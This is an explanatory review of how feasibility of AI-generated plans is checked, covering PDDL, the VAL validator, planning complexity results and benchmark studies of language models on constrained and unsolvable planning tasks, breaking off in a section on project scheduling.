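# Do AI-Generated Plans Respect Physical and Resource Limits?

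## What makes a plan feasible and how feasibility is checked

In artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence of actions, a schedule or a design offered as a way to reach a stated goal. For decades most plans came from planners, specialised programs that search through possible actions by fixed rules. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, now write plans too, including delivery rounds, satellite timetables, recipes, floor plans and instructions for robots. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that the best of these models have caught up with the specialised programs on puzzles from planning competitions. A fluent plan can still require more electricity than a battery holds or a longer day than the crew can work, and its wording may not show the problem.

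A plan is feasible if someone can carry it out with the available resources, without breaking a physical law or a binding limit, and doing so achieves the goal. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011), a paper first published in 2003 on a language for planning problems with time and numbers, calls a plan executable when every action in it can go ahead, and valid only when it also achieves the goal. A planner can also fail earlier, by misreading the problem, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI’s o1 Models*. In one of their puzzles, two balls were already in the room where a robot had to put them, but o1-preview, an OpenAI model of that year, planned to carry them to a different room.

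A feasible plan can still be unsafe, poor or wasteful. A courier who has been awake for twenty hours may well finish the round, so the plan is feasible despite the danger. A route can also be feasible but poor, such as one that crosses the same bridge four times. In an example from Fox and Long, a truck in Rome must get to Paris and a car in Paris must get to Rome, each with 100 units of fuel. The car has to go through Berlin, which uses 40 + 30 = 70 units. The truck can drive straight to Paris for 35 units or go through Berlin for 80. Both plans are valid, but the one with the direct route uses 105 units in total and the one with the detour uses 150. An instruction to minimise total fuel would make the first plan preferable, but the second would still be feasible. If the truck started with only 75 units, though, the detour would fail, because the truck would reach Berlin with 35 units and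 need 40 to get to Paris.

### Limits, hard and soft, stated and unstated

A plan uses up energy, material, money and time as it proceeds, so checking these limits requires a running total. Capacity limits have to be checked at each moment, because a truck rated for two tonnes can move forty tonnes in a day over many trips but can never carry three at once. Checking geometry and strength requires computing positions and stresses, for example to determine whether a sofa will turn the corner of a stairwell or a beam will hold the floor above it.

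A hard constraint is a limit that a plan must not break, such as the capacity of a battery. A soft constraint is a preference or convention. Breaking it makes the plan worse but does not rule it out. The same quantity can be involved in both kinds. In the Rome and Paris example, the fuel in the tank is a hard constraint, while the total fuel burned is a matter of preference. A budget can be either, depending on whether more money can be borrowed. The standard planning language has had an extension for constraints and preferences since 2005, according to the version list on Planning.Wiki, an online reference for the field.

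People state some limits and leave others out. An unstated condition is a physical requirement that the request does not mention but that the goal depends on. For example, someone who orders ice cream for a party does not add that the delivery van's freezer must stay on. The omission matters because a plan can break an unstated condition without any action failing. If the driver switches the freezer off to save the van's battery, the van still arrives on time, but the ice cream has melted. This is a latent failure, an error that blocks no action and shows only later. An immediate failure is an action that nobody can carry out because something it requires is missing. If the battery runs flat, for instance, the van stops and everyone can see the problem.

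Formal models have similar gaps. Fox and Long point out that their own example sets no limit on how much fuel a vehicle can hold. If the model included a refuelling action and the goal were to maximise the fuel left at the end, there would be no best plan, because refuelling once more would always improve the score.

### Writing a plan so that a program can check it

The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and the committee of the 1998 planning competition released so that researchers could compare planners on the same problems. A PDDL problem consists of a domain, which lists the kinds of action, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. McDermott's maxim for the language was "physics, not advice", meaning that a problem should describe how the world behaves without giving hints about how to search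 for a plan.

A state, in the version that Fox and Long define, has three components: a time, the set of facts true at that time, and a list of numbers such as fuel levels or temperatures. An action has a precondition, which is what must be true before anyone can carry it out, and an effect, which is what it changes. Whatever the effect does not mention stays as it was. The goal is a condition on the final state. A "drive" action for an electric van, modelled on the one in their paper, looks like this:

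```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v - van ?a ?b - stop)
  :precondition (and (parked ?v ?a)
                     (road ?a ?b)
                     (>= (charge ?v) (leg-energy ?a ?b)))
  :effect (and (not (parked ?v ?a))
               (parked ?v ?b)
               (decrease (charge ?v) (leg-energy ?a ?b))))
```

Variables start with a question mark, and the comparison sign comes before the two values it compares. A van can drive from stop *a* to stop *b* if it is at *a*, a road joins the two, and the battery holds at least the energy the leg takes. The drive moves the van to *b* and reduces its charge by that amount. Without the battery condition in the third line of the precondition, the van could drive forever, and a program checking the plan would find no error.

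A validator is a program that steps through a plan and reports whether it follows every stated rule and reaches the goal. The best known is VAL, which Fox and Long's group built for the 2002 International Planning Competition, where the organisers had about 5,000 plans to check. Corrêa and his co-authors later used it to check plans written by language models. VAL starts from the initial state and takes the actions in order, checking whether each action's precondition holds in the current state. If it does, VAL removes the facts the action makes false, adds the new ones, updates the numbers and moves to the next action. If it doesn't, the plan is invalid. After the last action, VAL checks whether the goal has been reached. When actions overlap in time, it also checks that no action reads a value at the instant another changes it.

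Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, added advice on repairing invalid plans, because a verdict of "invalid" alone is little help to whoever has to fix the plan. In their example, a factory machine has a long and complicated start-up condition, which fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. VAL identifies the part of the condition that failed and, for a numeric condition, gives the current values. It does not propose the missing action, because in the worst case finding a repair is as hard as planning from scratch. Howey and colleagues had in mind human planners working on space operations, whose goals might be political, ambiguous or secret and would not fit into any planning language. These planners could still use the program to test whether a plan would run, without having to state their goals.

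### One van, two rounds

A delivery van has 54 kWh of usable battery energy and uses 0.25 kWh per kilometre. A language model proposes a 220 km round with three stops and no charging on the way.

| Leg | Distance (km) | Charge before (kWh) | Energy needed (kWh) | Charge after (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to A | 60 | 54.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 |
| A to B | 50 | 39.0 | 12.5 | 26.5 |
| B to C | 60 | 26.5 | 15.0 | 11.5 |
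| C to depot | 50 | 11.5 | 12.5 | precondition fails |

No leg needs more than 15 kWh, so a van with a full battery could complete any one of them. The plan fails because all the legs draw on a single charge. A validator rejects the last action because its energy precondition requires 12.5 kWh and only 11.5 kWh remains. The van would run out of charge four kilometres from the depot.

How badly a plan fails, or how narrowly it passes, is its margin, the distance between what the plan demands and the limit, as a share of the limit:

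margin = (limit − demand) / limit

For the 220 km round, the demand is 220 × 0.25 = 55 kWh and the margin is (54 − 55)/54, or about −2%. A negative margin means the plan breaks the limit. If a plan faces several limits, its smallest margin determines whether it is feasible.

Suppose the planner moves stop C closer to the depot, cutting the last leg to 35 km. The round is now 205 km and needs 51.25 kWh, which leaves a margin of +5%, so the validator accepts it. Then the weather turns cold, consumption rises to 0.275 kWh per kilometre, and the same round needs 56.4 kWh, a margin of about −4%. The van leaves stop C with 7.25 kWh and runs out of charge about nine kilometres from the depot. The validator's arithmetic was correct, but its model used a single consumption figure that did not account for temperature.

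A plan can absorb a fractional rise *r* in demand only if its margin is at least *r*/(1 + *r*). A 10% rise requires a margin of 9.1%, which limits this van to rounds of about 196 km in the cold. The 5% margin of the shorter round covers a rise in consumption of at most about 5.4%. Setting a margin this way requires knowing beforehand that consumption varies, and by how much.

### Quantities that change during an action

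For the van, a single multiplication would have shown that the first plan was infeasible. But totals can mislead when a resource goes up as well as down. Howey and colleagues describe a power model for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charged from solar panels while its instruments drew current. Early in the plotted interval, the activities used more power than the panels supplied, and the charge fell below its required minimum. The day's total supply could still match its total use, so comparing only those totals could miss the drop.

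PDDL2.1 supports a cautious way to model resource use, which Fox and Long call conservative resource updating. The model deducts all the energy a drive needs when the drive begins, so no other activity can use it. It adds the energy from a recharge only when the recharge ends. As a result, a validator will sometimes reject a plan that would have worked.

The other way is to follow the quantity through every instant, which is difficult. One sample condition in the VAL paper requires *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 to stay above zero while *t* runs from 0 to 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, so a check of the two ends passes, but the condition fails from about *t* = 0.34 to *t* = 1.31, and at *t* = 1 the expression equals −1. To rule out such failures, a program must find every point where the curve crosses zero. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*,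 used classical theorems about the roots of polynomials to do this and ruled out shortcuts that might miss a root. The guarantee then covered only simple curves. A year later VAL could also handle some exponential curves, which the Beagle 2 power model needed.

Precision also limits what a numeric check can establish. Fox and Long give the example of a plan in which something must happen at time √2. No finite decimal equals √2, so a validator that required exact values would reject every version of the plan that anyone could write down. VAL therefore accepts numbers within a small tolerance, which means that passing with a margin near zero doesn't show that the plan meets its limits. Computer scientists working on timed systems proposed a stricter test that accepts a plan only if all slightly different versions of it would also succeed. Fox and Long liked the idea but noted that the computation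 is intractable. Requiring a healthy margin is a rough but practical substitute.

A simulator replaces the validator for designs and for plans whose physics can't be expressed as preconditions and effects. It is a program that computes the physical consequences of a plan or design, such as the sag of a floor or the path of a robot arm. A checker is anything that decides whether a plan is acceptable, whether a validator, a simulator, a person or another language model. A language model used as a checker is called a judge model, and it gives its verdict without a step-by-step proof.

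### Checking a plan and finding one

A validator checks a given plan in one pass, computing each state from the one before, without any search. Fox and Long note that the work stays manageable as plans get longer, provided no quantity changes continuously. This also holds with continuous change if the quantities follow simple curves over time.

Deciding whether any plan exists is far harder. A problem with *n* true-or-false facts has up to 2ⁿ states, or more than a billion for thirty facts, and the shortest plan may be exponentially long. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that this decision is PSPACE-complete, even for problems without numeric quantities. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows as a power of the input size, with no limit on time, and a PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as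 any in that class.

Bylander proved the memory bound with a program that checks whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another. The program tries every possible halfway state and, for each, checks the two halves in the same way, as plans of at most *N*/2 steps. After *n* halvings, even a plan of 2ⁿ steps is reduced to single actions, so the program needs to remember only about one state per halving at any moment, though its running time is enormous. Bylander also showed how to turn each rule of a memory-limited Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, into a planning action. An efficient method for planning would therefore be an efficient method for everything such machines can compute.

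Simplifying the actions helps little. The problem is just as hard when each action has only two preconditions and two effects. The difficulty with one of each was still unknown in February 2026, when *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) addressed that case. Two of Bylander's easier cases bear on feasibility. If actions can only make facts true and never undo them, so that nothing is used up, the shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts, and the problem is in a lower complexity class. If actions have no preconditions, the problem becomes easy, which suggests that most of the difficulty of planning comes from keeping each step possible.

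Planning becomes even harder when numeric quantities are unrestricted. Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that the existence of a plan is then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) explains why. Each numeric quantity can act as a register in a simple computer that can only add, subtract and compare with zero. Two registers are enough to imitate any computation, so a method that always decided whether a plan exists would also decide whether any given program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Planning is undecidable even with just two numbers and one true-or-false fact, but Helal and Lakemeyer proved that it is decidable with two numbers and no such facts.

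None of this makes a real van's problem undecidable. Battery charge has a minimum and a maximum, and if every quantity has fixed bounds and changes in whole steps, the number of states is finite and a search will end. A program can quickly check a proposed plan, but not a claim that no plan exists, including a language model's claim that a task is impossible. One rejected plan is also little evidence that the task is impossible, because a van that cannot finish its round with the stops in one order might finish it in another.

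### Why no list of preconditions is complete

Adding temperature to the model could fix the cold-weather failure, but headwinds, an ageing battery, a closed road or a flat tyre could still make the plan fail. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) calls the difficulty of listing every such condition the qualification problem. In his example, crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. Anyone can keep adding requirements, so the rule for using a boat soon becomes too long to apply and is still incomplete.

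McCarthy illustrates the difficulty with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. He imagines a solver who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since nobody said that there was no bridge. When shown the proper solution, the solver objects that the boat may leak. Logic alone cannot refute either suggestion, because the puzzle rules out neither a bridge nor a leak. People get by because they assume that something is absent unless the facts they have imply it. McCarthy's formal version says that a boat will get its passengers across unless something prevents it, and then assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. A conclusion reached this way is provisional, since it must be withdrawn if the boat turns out to leak, whereas a theorem in ordinary deduction still holds when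 new facts are added.

McCarthy argues that giving bridges and leaks small probabilities would not do the same job, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before such possibilities occur to them, and they can't assign a probability to something they haven't thought of. In the van example, a dispatcher with last winter's records can estimate a distribution for consumption per kilometre and use it to choose a margin, but has no distribution for anything missing from the records.

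McCarthy says that the assumption that nothing else is relevant works as a rule of inference in a puzzle but only as a rule of conjecture in life. The same distinction applies to plan validators. If a puzzle's rules are fully stated, a validator can show that a plan works. For a van on a road, it can show only that the plan would work if the model left out nothing that matters, and it cannot check that condition.

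A checker's rejections are more reliable than its acceptances. Adding a precondition can only rule plans out, so a plan that breaks a correctly stated limit stays infeasible however many more preconditions are added, while a plan that passes may fail the next one. A rejection can still be wrong if the model omits something helpful, like the unmentioned bridge. For example, the 220 km round might succeed if the last leg runs downhill and the brakes recharge the battery. A sensible user therefore goes ahead with a passing plan but leaves some margin, keeps watching, and extends the model each time a failure reveals something new.

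### What different kinds of evidence can show

Studies of AI-generated plans differ most in what they use to check the plans. When a puzzle's rules are fully stated, a validator can check plans exactly on large numbers of new tasks, so the error rates are trustworthy. They measure how well a model follows rules it is given. However, most of these puzzles involve few numerical quantities, and Corrêa and colleagues excluded numeric and timed problems from their comparison. Tests based on schedules, spacecraft and power networks do include such quantities, but the accuracy of their checks depends on the equations they use.

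No validator can measure whether a model accounts for a condition that nobody mentioned. To test this, researchers have to hide a condition on purpose and decide in advance what a competent answer would contain, so the scoring depends partly on human judgement. Household simulators instead carry out each action in a virtual kitchen and record the result, including latent failures, but only if the simulator's designers modelled them. For engineering designs, the limits are mostly strength and geometry, and building codes and structural calculations provide hard thresholds that show by how much a design passes or fails.

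Carrying out a plan in the world is the only way to test it against all its conditions at once, including those nobody listed. Such trials are few and expensive, and after a failure it can be hard to tell whether the cause was a bad plan, a worn gearbox or bad luck. Testing the checkers is difficult for a different reason. To count how often a judge model passes a bad plan, researchers need a verdict they trust more than the judge's, and that is easiest to get where a validator or simulator could have checked the plan instead.

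## Tests on planning puzzles whose rules are fully stated

Many studies of planning by language models use Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one and the goal is to reverse them. The hand lifts off the red block, puts it on the table, picks up the blue block and stacks it on the red one. A plan that began by picking up the blue block would fail at the first step, because the red block is on top of it.

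Blocksworld needs little search, because putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks from the bottom up always works. This takes at most four actions per block. But writing the plan requires tracking where every block is after each action, and one mistake makes the whole plan invalid.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published in 2023, turned Blocksworld and other competition puzzles into a standard test for language models. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and can be solved in at most 16 steps. Early models could not solve such puzzles reliably, according to the review of this work in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026). They failed almost completely when meaningless words replaced terms such as "block" and "stack". This change does not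 affect the puzzle's logic, and a classical planner does equally well on both versions. The models' failure therefore suggested that they relied on familiar words instead of working from the rules.

Kambhampati's group concluded that language models cannot plan, and stated this in the title of a 2024 position paper. In the group's view, language models match patterns in text and cannot reason through a long series of dependent steps. The group also found that models could not reliably check their own plans, and proposed pairing them with external checkers.

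In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and renamed a growing share of the terms in each. Qwen 2.5-72B, an openly available model from 2024, solved 67.5% of the problems with the original terms, 47.5% with half the terms replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. The length of the shortest plans did not change, so the wording must have caused the drop.

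The scores are a poor guide to what models can do because Debnath and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens (words and word fragments). The shortest plans had at most ten steps and fit easily within that limit, but long written reasoning would not. The limit was the same for every version, so the comparison between versions is more informative, although nonsense names may use more tokens. The sample was also small. In another test in the same paper, with 40 problems of each kind, the model solved 30% with ordinary names and 35% with disguised ones.

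The same paper also measured how hard each problem was for a search program. It used a shortcut, assuming that actions never undo anything, which is the easy case Bylander identified. Under this assumption, the program finds the earliest step at which each unmet goal fact could become true, then adds up those step numbers. Ranking problems by this sum and by the length of their shortest plan gave an average correlation of 0.93. The sum cannot predict the effect of disguised names, because renaming leaves it unchanged.

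### Competition puzzles against the best planners

Some language models can now produce valid plans for puzzles whose rules are fully stated. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight puzzles from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and plans for some tasks had more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files that define the task, two solved examples from other puzzles and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL, a plan-checking program, checked the models' plans. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

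Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, and LAMA, an older planner that many studies use as a baseline, solved 204. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, while its predecessors GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 solved 20 and 0. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45 for each puzzle, with the two models' results on disguised versions in the last two columns.

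| Puzzle | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 | 21 | 31 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 23 | 44 | 38 | 40 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 10 | 18 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
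| Rovers | Collect samples and images, send data | 31 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto target squares | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 27 | 34 | 21 |
| Total | | 234 | 245 | 205 | 231 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, two puzzles whose plans repeat the same few steps many times. It solved 89 of their 90 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. On the other six puzzles, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 156. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst relative to the planners on Rovers, where it solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. Repetition may help less on Rovers because a plan has to interleave different jobs for as many as 29 vehicles. Rovers is also among the closest of the eight puzzles to a real operation with shared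 equipment.

Long plans also cause errors. The Miconic puzzles need no clever search, because a lift can always deliver its passengers one at a time. All three classical planners solved every Miconic task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve nine. The models can still produce very long valid plans, including a 1,729-step Miconic plan from GPT-5.

With the names disguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks (a 6% drop), GPT-5 solved 53 fewer (a 26% drop), and GPT-4.1 no longer solved any. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so it could have recalled solutions to them from its training data. But it never recognised the other four puzzles, and its total fell by seven tasks in each group, so recognising a puzzle gave it no visible advantage.

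The language models need far more computing power than the planners. A classical planner runs on one processor core and typically finishes within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, uses more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. On some disguised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

The comparison also accepted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. But *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro tends to find plans close to the shortest, at least in Blocksworld. For physical feasibility, the exclusion of numeric and timed tasks matters more, because no model had to keep a battery above its minimum charge or finish a job before a deadline.

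### Adding one more rule

Real requests often come with an unusual condition, such as a door that must stay shut or a truck that is out of service. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added a one-sentence condition of this kind to each of 100 Blocksworld problems and 100 problems in CoinCollector, a game about finding a coin in a house. One condition, for instance, is that whenever the red block moves, the yellow block must move immediately afterwards.

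The models either wrote the plan themselves or translated the problem into a formal language, such as PDDL, so that a conventional solver could search for the plan. VAL checked the results in both cases. The table shows the percentage of Blocksworld problems solved before and after the researchers added the sentence.

| Model | Direct plan, before | Direct plan, after | PDDL and solver, before | PDDL and solver, after |
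|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 59 | 97 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 69 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (with reasoning) | 92 | 48 | 65 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 | 27 | 39 | 11 |

The best model lost about 40% of its score, and some weaker ones lost more than half. Using a solver did not prevent the loss, because a solver enforces only the rules that the model has written down correctly. Gemini 3 Flash solved 74% of the problems instead of 60% when it first described the basic problem in PDDL and then edited the description to include the new rule.

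The added rule reduced success more when the puzzle was larger or disguised. With 50 blocks, Gemini 3 Flash directly solved 97% of the basic problems but 42% of those with the added rule. When the researchers disguised the names, its PDDL descriptions led to a valid plan every time without the added rule and 31% of the time with it.

Two features of the benchmark probably exaggerate the loss. First, some of the added sentences contradict the original problem. For example, the problem may begin with the red block on the blue one, while the added sentence puts both on the table. The model has to treat the second description as replacing the first, which tests interpretation more than planning. Second, some added sentences make the task impossible, such as a rule that no stack may be more than one block high when the goal is a stack of two. The prompt for direct planning only asks for a plan,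 and the score is the share of plans that VAL accepts, so the model cannot succeed on an impossible problem.

*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) avoids impossible tasks by generating its constraints with a program. The program finds a shortest plan for a puzzle and then looks for a constraint that this plan breaks. A classical planner confirms that the constrained puzzle still has a solution and computes that solution's length. Each constraint requires something to be true throughout the plan, at some point in it, during at most one unbroken period, or before or after something else.

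In one puzzle, a robot has to reach a red ball in another room. It can get there in four actions by going through a green door. The added conditions require that the door stay locked and that a purple box be in the room with the ball at some point. The shortest plan then takes 14 actions, and the robot has to use other doors and move the box. OpenAI's o3 tried to pick up the box without facing it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to drop the box while facing a door, where there was no free space. DeepSeek-R1 went to the ball and ignored the box.

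Mantenoglou and colleagues asked models for the shortest possible plans. In Blocksworld, o3 found one for 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. The demand for a shortest plan explains only part of this decline, because with ten constraints most models failed to produce a valid plan of any length for most problems. Each added constraint also tends to lengthen the solution, so the test cannot show how much of the decline comes from having more rules to follow and how much from having to write a longer plan. The checking program replaced any badly written action with the nearest legal one, which may have spoiled some of Claude's and DeepSeek's plans, but o3's Blocksworld plans never needed this correction, so formatting errors do not explain its decline.

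### Why the scores differ so much

The competition results and the constraint studies differ partly because neither constraint study included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of models does not explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek-R1 was tested in all three and GPT-5 also did worse as Mantenoglou and colleagues added constraints. Puzzle size is not the main reason either, since Gemini 3 Flash handled 50 blocks almost perfectly until it had to follow one more rule.

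The form of the task also matters. Corrêa and colleagues gave the models exact PDDL and accepted any valid plan, while the constraint studies described the problems in English. Output limits can also have a large effect. At ten tokens per action, a 1,000-step plan takes 10,000 tokens, so a model limited to 2,048 could not write it out. Such a limit did not affect the constraint results of Mantenoglou and colleagues, who allowed 40,000 to 128,000 tokens for models that reason before answering.

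The most likely remaining explanation is that the models use general methods for familiar puzzles, and an unusual rule can make such a method fail. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and builds the goal from scratch. This method fails if a constraint forbids putting a certain block on the table, but it still works with disguised names if the model interprets the rules correctly. Testing this explanation would require adding constraints to the large competition tasks, in PDDL, and giving both versions to the same model. If the explanation is right, a high score on a standard puzzle is weak evidence that a model can plan a delivery round with one awkward condition.

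### Where the plans break

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) counts planning errors by recording the first one in each failed plan. The 50 tasks came from five puzzles, including a new one that involves assigning traffic to computer servers without exceeding their capacity. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none of which reasons at length before answering. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks.

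In this study, 89% of the failed plans contained an action whose precondition did not hold. Plans that could run but missed the goal were much rarer.

The models did worse when they acted one step at a time than when they wrote a whole plan first. The best success rate fell from 78% to 40%, even though the models could check the current state at any time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting step by step need not be harder in their set-up, because an agent can read the task, write a complete plan and then carry it out. The models checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, and they never checked it in more than half of the runs in which they took any action. An impossible action ended the run, as it might with real machinery.

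A model limited to legal moves can still fail to solve a puzzle. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. An outside program offered the models only legal moves, but none of them solved any puzzles. They kept returning to earlier positions or made moves that brought them no closer to the goal.

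### Tasks that have no solution

Sometimes the correct answer is that no plan exists. An agent that cannot recognise this may use up a budget or damage equipment pursuing an impossible goal. Ten of the 50 tasks in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues were impossible. In one, the researchers had removed the only truck in the destination city, and in another they had reduced a server's capacity below its required load. The instructions included a way for the models to declare a task unsolvable.

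The models correctly identified impossible tasks in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. This figure overstates their ability, because 13 of the 22 correct answers from models writing complete plans concerned one task, in which a robot could never pick up a ball. On the other nine tasks, these models were right in 9 of 216 attempts, or about 4%. The models almost always assumed that a solution existed. They were not generally hesitant or confused about the instruction, since they wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

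Comparing the server's capacity with its load is enough to show that these tasks are impossible, although proving that no plan exists can require an enormous search in other cases. The failures therefore suggest that the models did not check whether the tasks were possible.

Models that reason before answering do better, though the evidence is uneven. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OpenAI's o1-preview recognised 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports a larger improvement in tests on pictures of mazes, including 28 with no route to the exit. GPT-5.4 claimed that a route existed in 25 of these without reasoning, and in six with a medium amount of reasoning. A maze is an easy case, however, because a model can mark every square it can reach and check whether the exit is among them. Most planning puzzles have far too many states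 for this.

The wording of the request also affects whether models notice that a task is unsolvable. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5 was the most reliable model on unsolvable tasks. Models were generally much better at spotting contradictory instructions than at noticing that necessary information was missing. When the researchers removed a tool the task required, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly and open-source models often went ahead anyway. The benchmark has no formal model of its tasks, so its verdicts are less certain than a validator's.

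Recognising a dead end may depend on a different ability from choosing the next step. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked small open models 1,040 questions about planning puzzles. Some questions were local, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. Others concerned everything that could happen later, such as whether any series of actions could make a given fact true. Two separate abilities explained the pattern of answers better than a single one:

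p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

p is the chance of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ measure how much the question demands of each. σ turns the difference between each ability and its demand into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies these two numbers, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the numbers are 0.95 and 0.2, the model has a 19% chance of answering correctly, and raising the first number to 1 would increase that chance only to 20%.

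Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, which covers the local questions, but barely affected the second. Letting the models record visited states and dead ends in files did not generally help either. The largest model had 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the result may not hold for the much larger leading systems. If it does, it would explain how a model could become good at writing valid plans but stay poor at recognising when none exists.

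Impossible tasks can also mislead the people who write the tests. In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed once puzzles passed a certain size. In one puzzle, similar to McCarthy's missionaries and cannibals, the models had to get pairs of actors and agents across a river. No actor could be with another actor's agent unless their own agent was there too. With a boat that holds three, five pairs can cross but six cannot. The researchers included crossings with six or more pairs and marked models as failing when they didn't solve them.

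Alex Lawsen pointed out this error in a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He also objected to the use of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Solving it with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for fifteen discs, and he argued that models were running out of space to write the moves down. His objections invalidate the results on the largest river crossings and weaken the evidence from the tallest towers. They do not explain the failures that the Apple researchers reported on small puzzles, such as getting three pairs across in a boat that holds two, which can be done in 11 trips.

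### Rules that the model already has

In all these tests, the model receives the rules it needs. For example, one of the puzzles from Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues involves finding beds for hospital patients. The instructions state that a bed is dirty after a patient leaves, and a valid plan must account for this. A manager asking for a bed plan on a real ward would probably not mention it. A plan that put the next patient in a dirty bed would run without any error, and the infection might appear days later. A model's score on the puzzle cannot show whether the model would have thought of cleaning the bed without being told.

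## Tests on schedules, space missions and power networks

Most real plans rely on shared, limited resources, such as a crew, a battery or a power line. Corrêa and colleagues did not include numeric limits in their comparison, but other researchers have tested whether language models can stay within such limits on problems involving project schedules, factory orders, satellites and electricity grids.

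### Three jobs and one crew

Suppose a crew of four has three jobs to do. Job A takes three workers two hours. Job B takes two workers three hours. Job C takes one worker two hours and cannot start until A is finished. A and B cannot overlap because together they need five workers.

| Schedule | A (hours) | B (hours) | C (hours) | Most workers needed at once | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
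| A and B start together | 0–2 | 0–3 | 2–4 | 5 | 4 hours |
| A first, then B and C | 0–2 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 3 | 5 hours |
| One job at a time | 0–2 | 2–5 | 5–7 | 3 | 7 hours |

The first schedule puts the jobs in a legal order and gives each one enough time, but for two hours it needs one worker more than the crew has, a margin of −25%. Comparing total worker-hours does not reveal the problem, because the jobs need 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 and four workers supply 16 in four hours. The second schedule is the fastest possible, because A and B take five hours between them. The third is feasible but wastes two hours.

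This is a small case of the resource-constrained project scheduling problem. In the general form, job *i* starts at time sᵢ, lasts pᵢ and needs an amount qᵢ of some resource, whose capacity at time *t* is c(t). If job *i* must come before job *j*, then

sⱼ ≥ sᵢ + pᵢ

and at every time *t*, for all the jobs running at that moment,

Σ qᵢ ≤ c(t)

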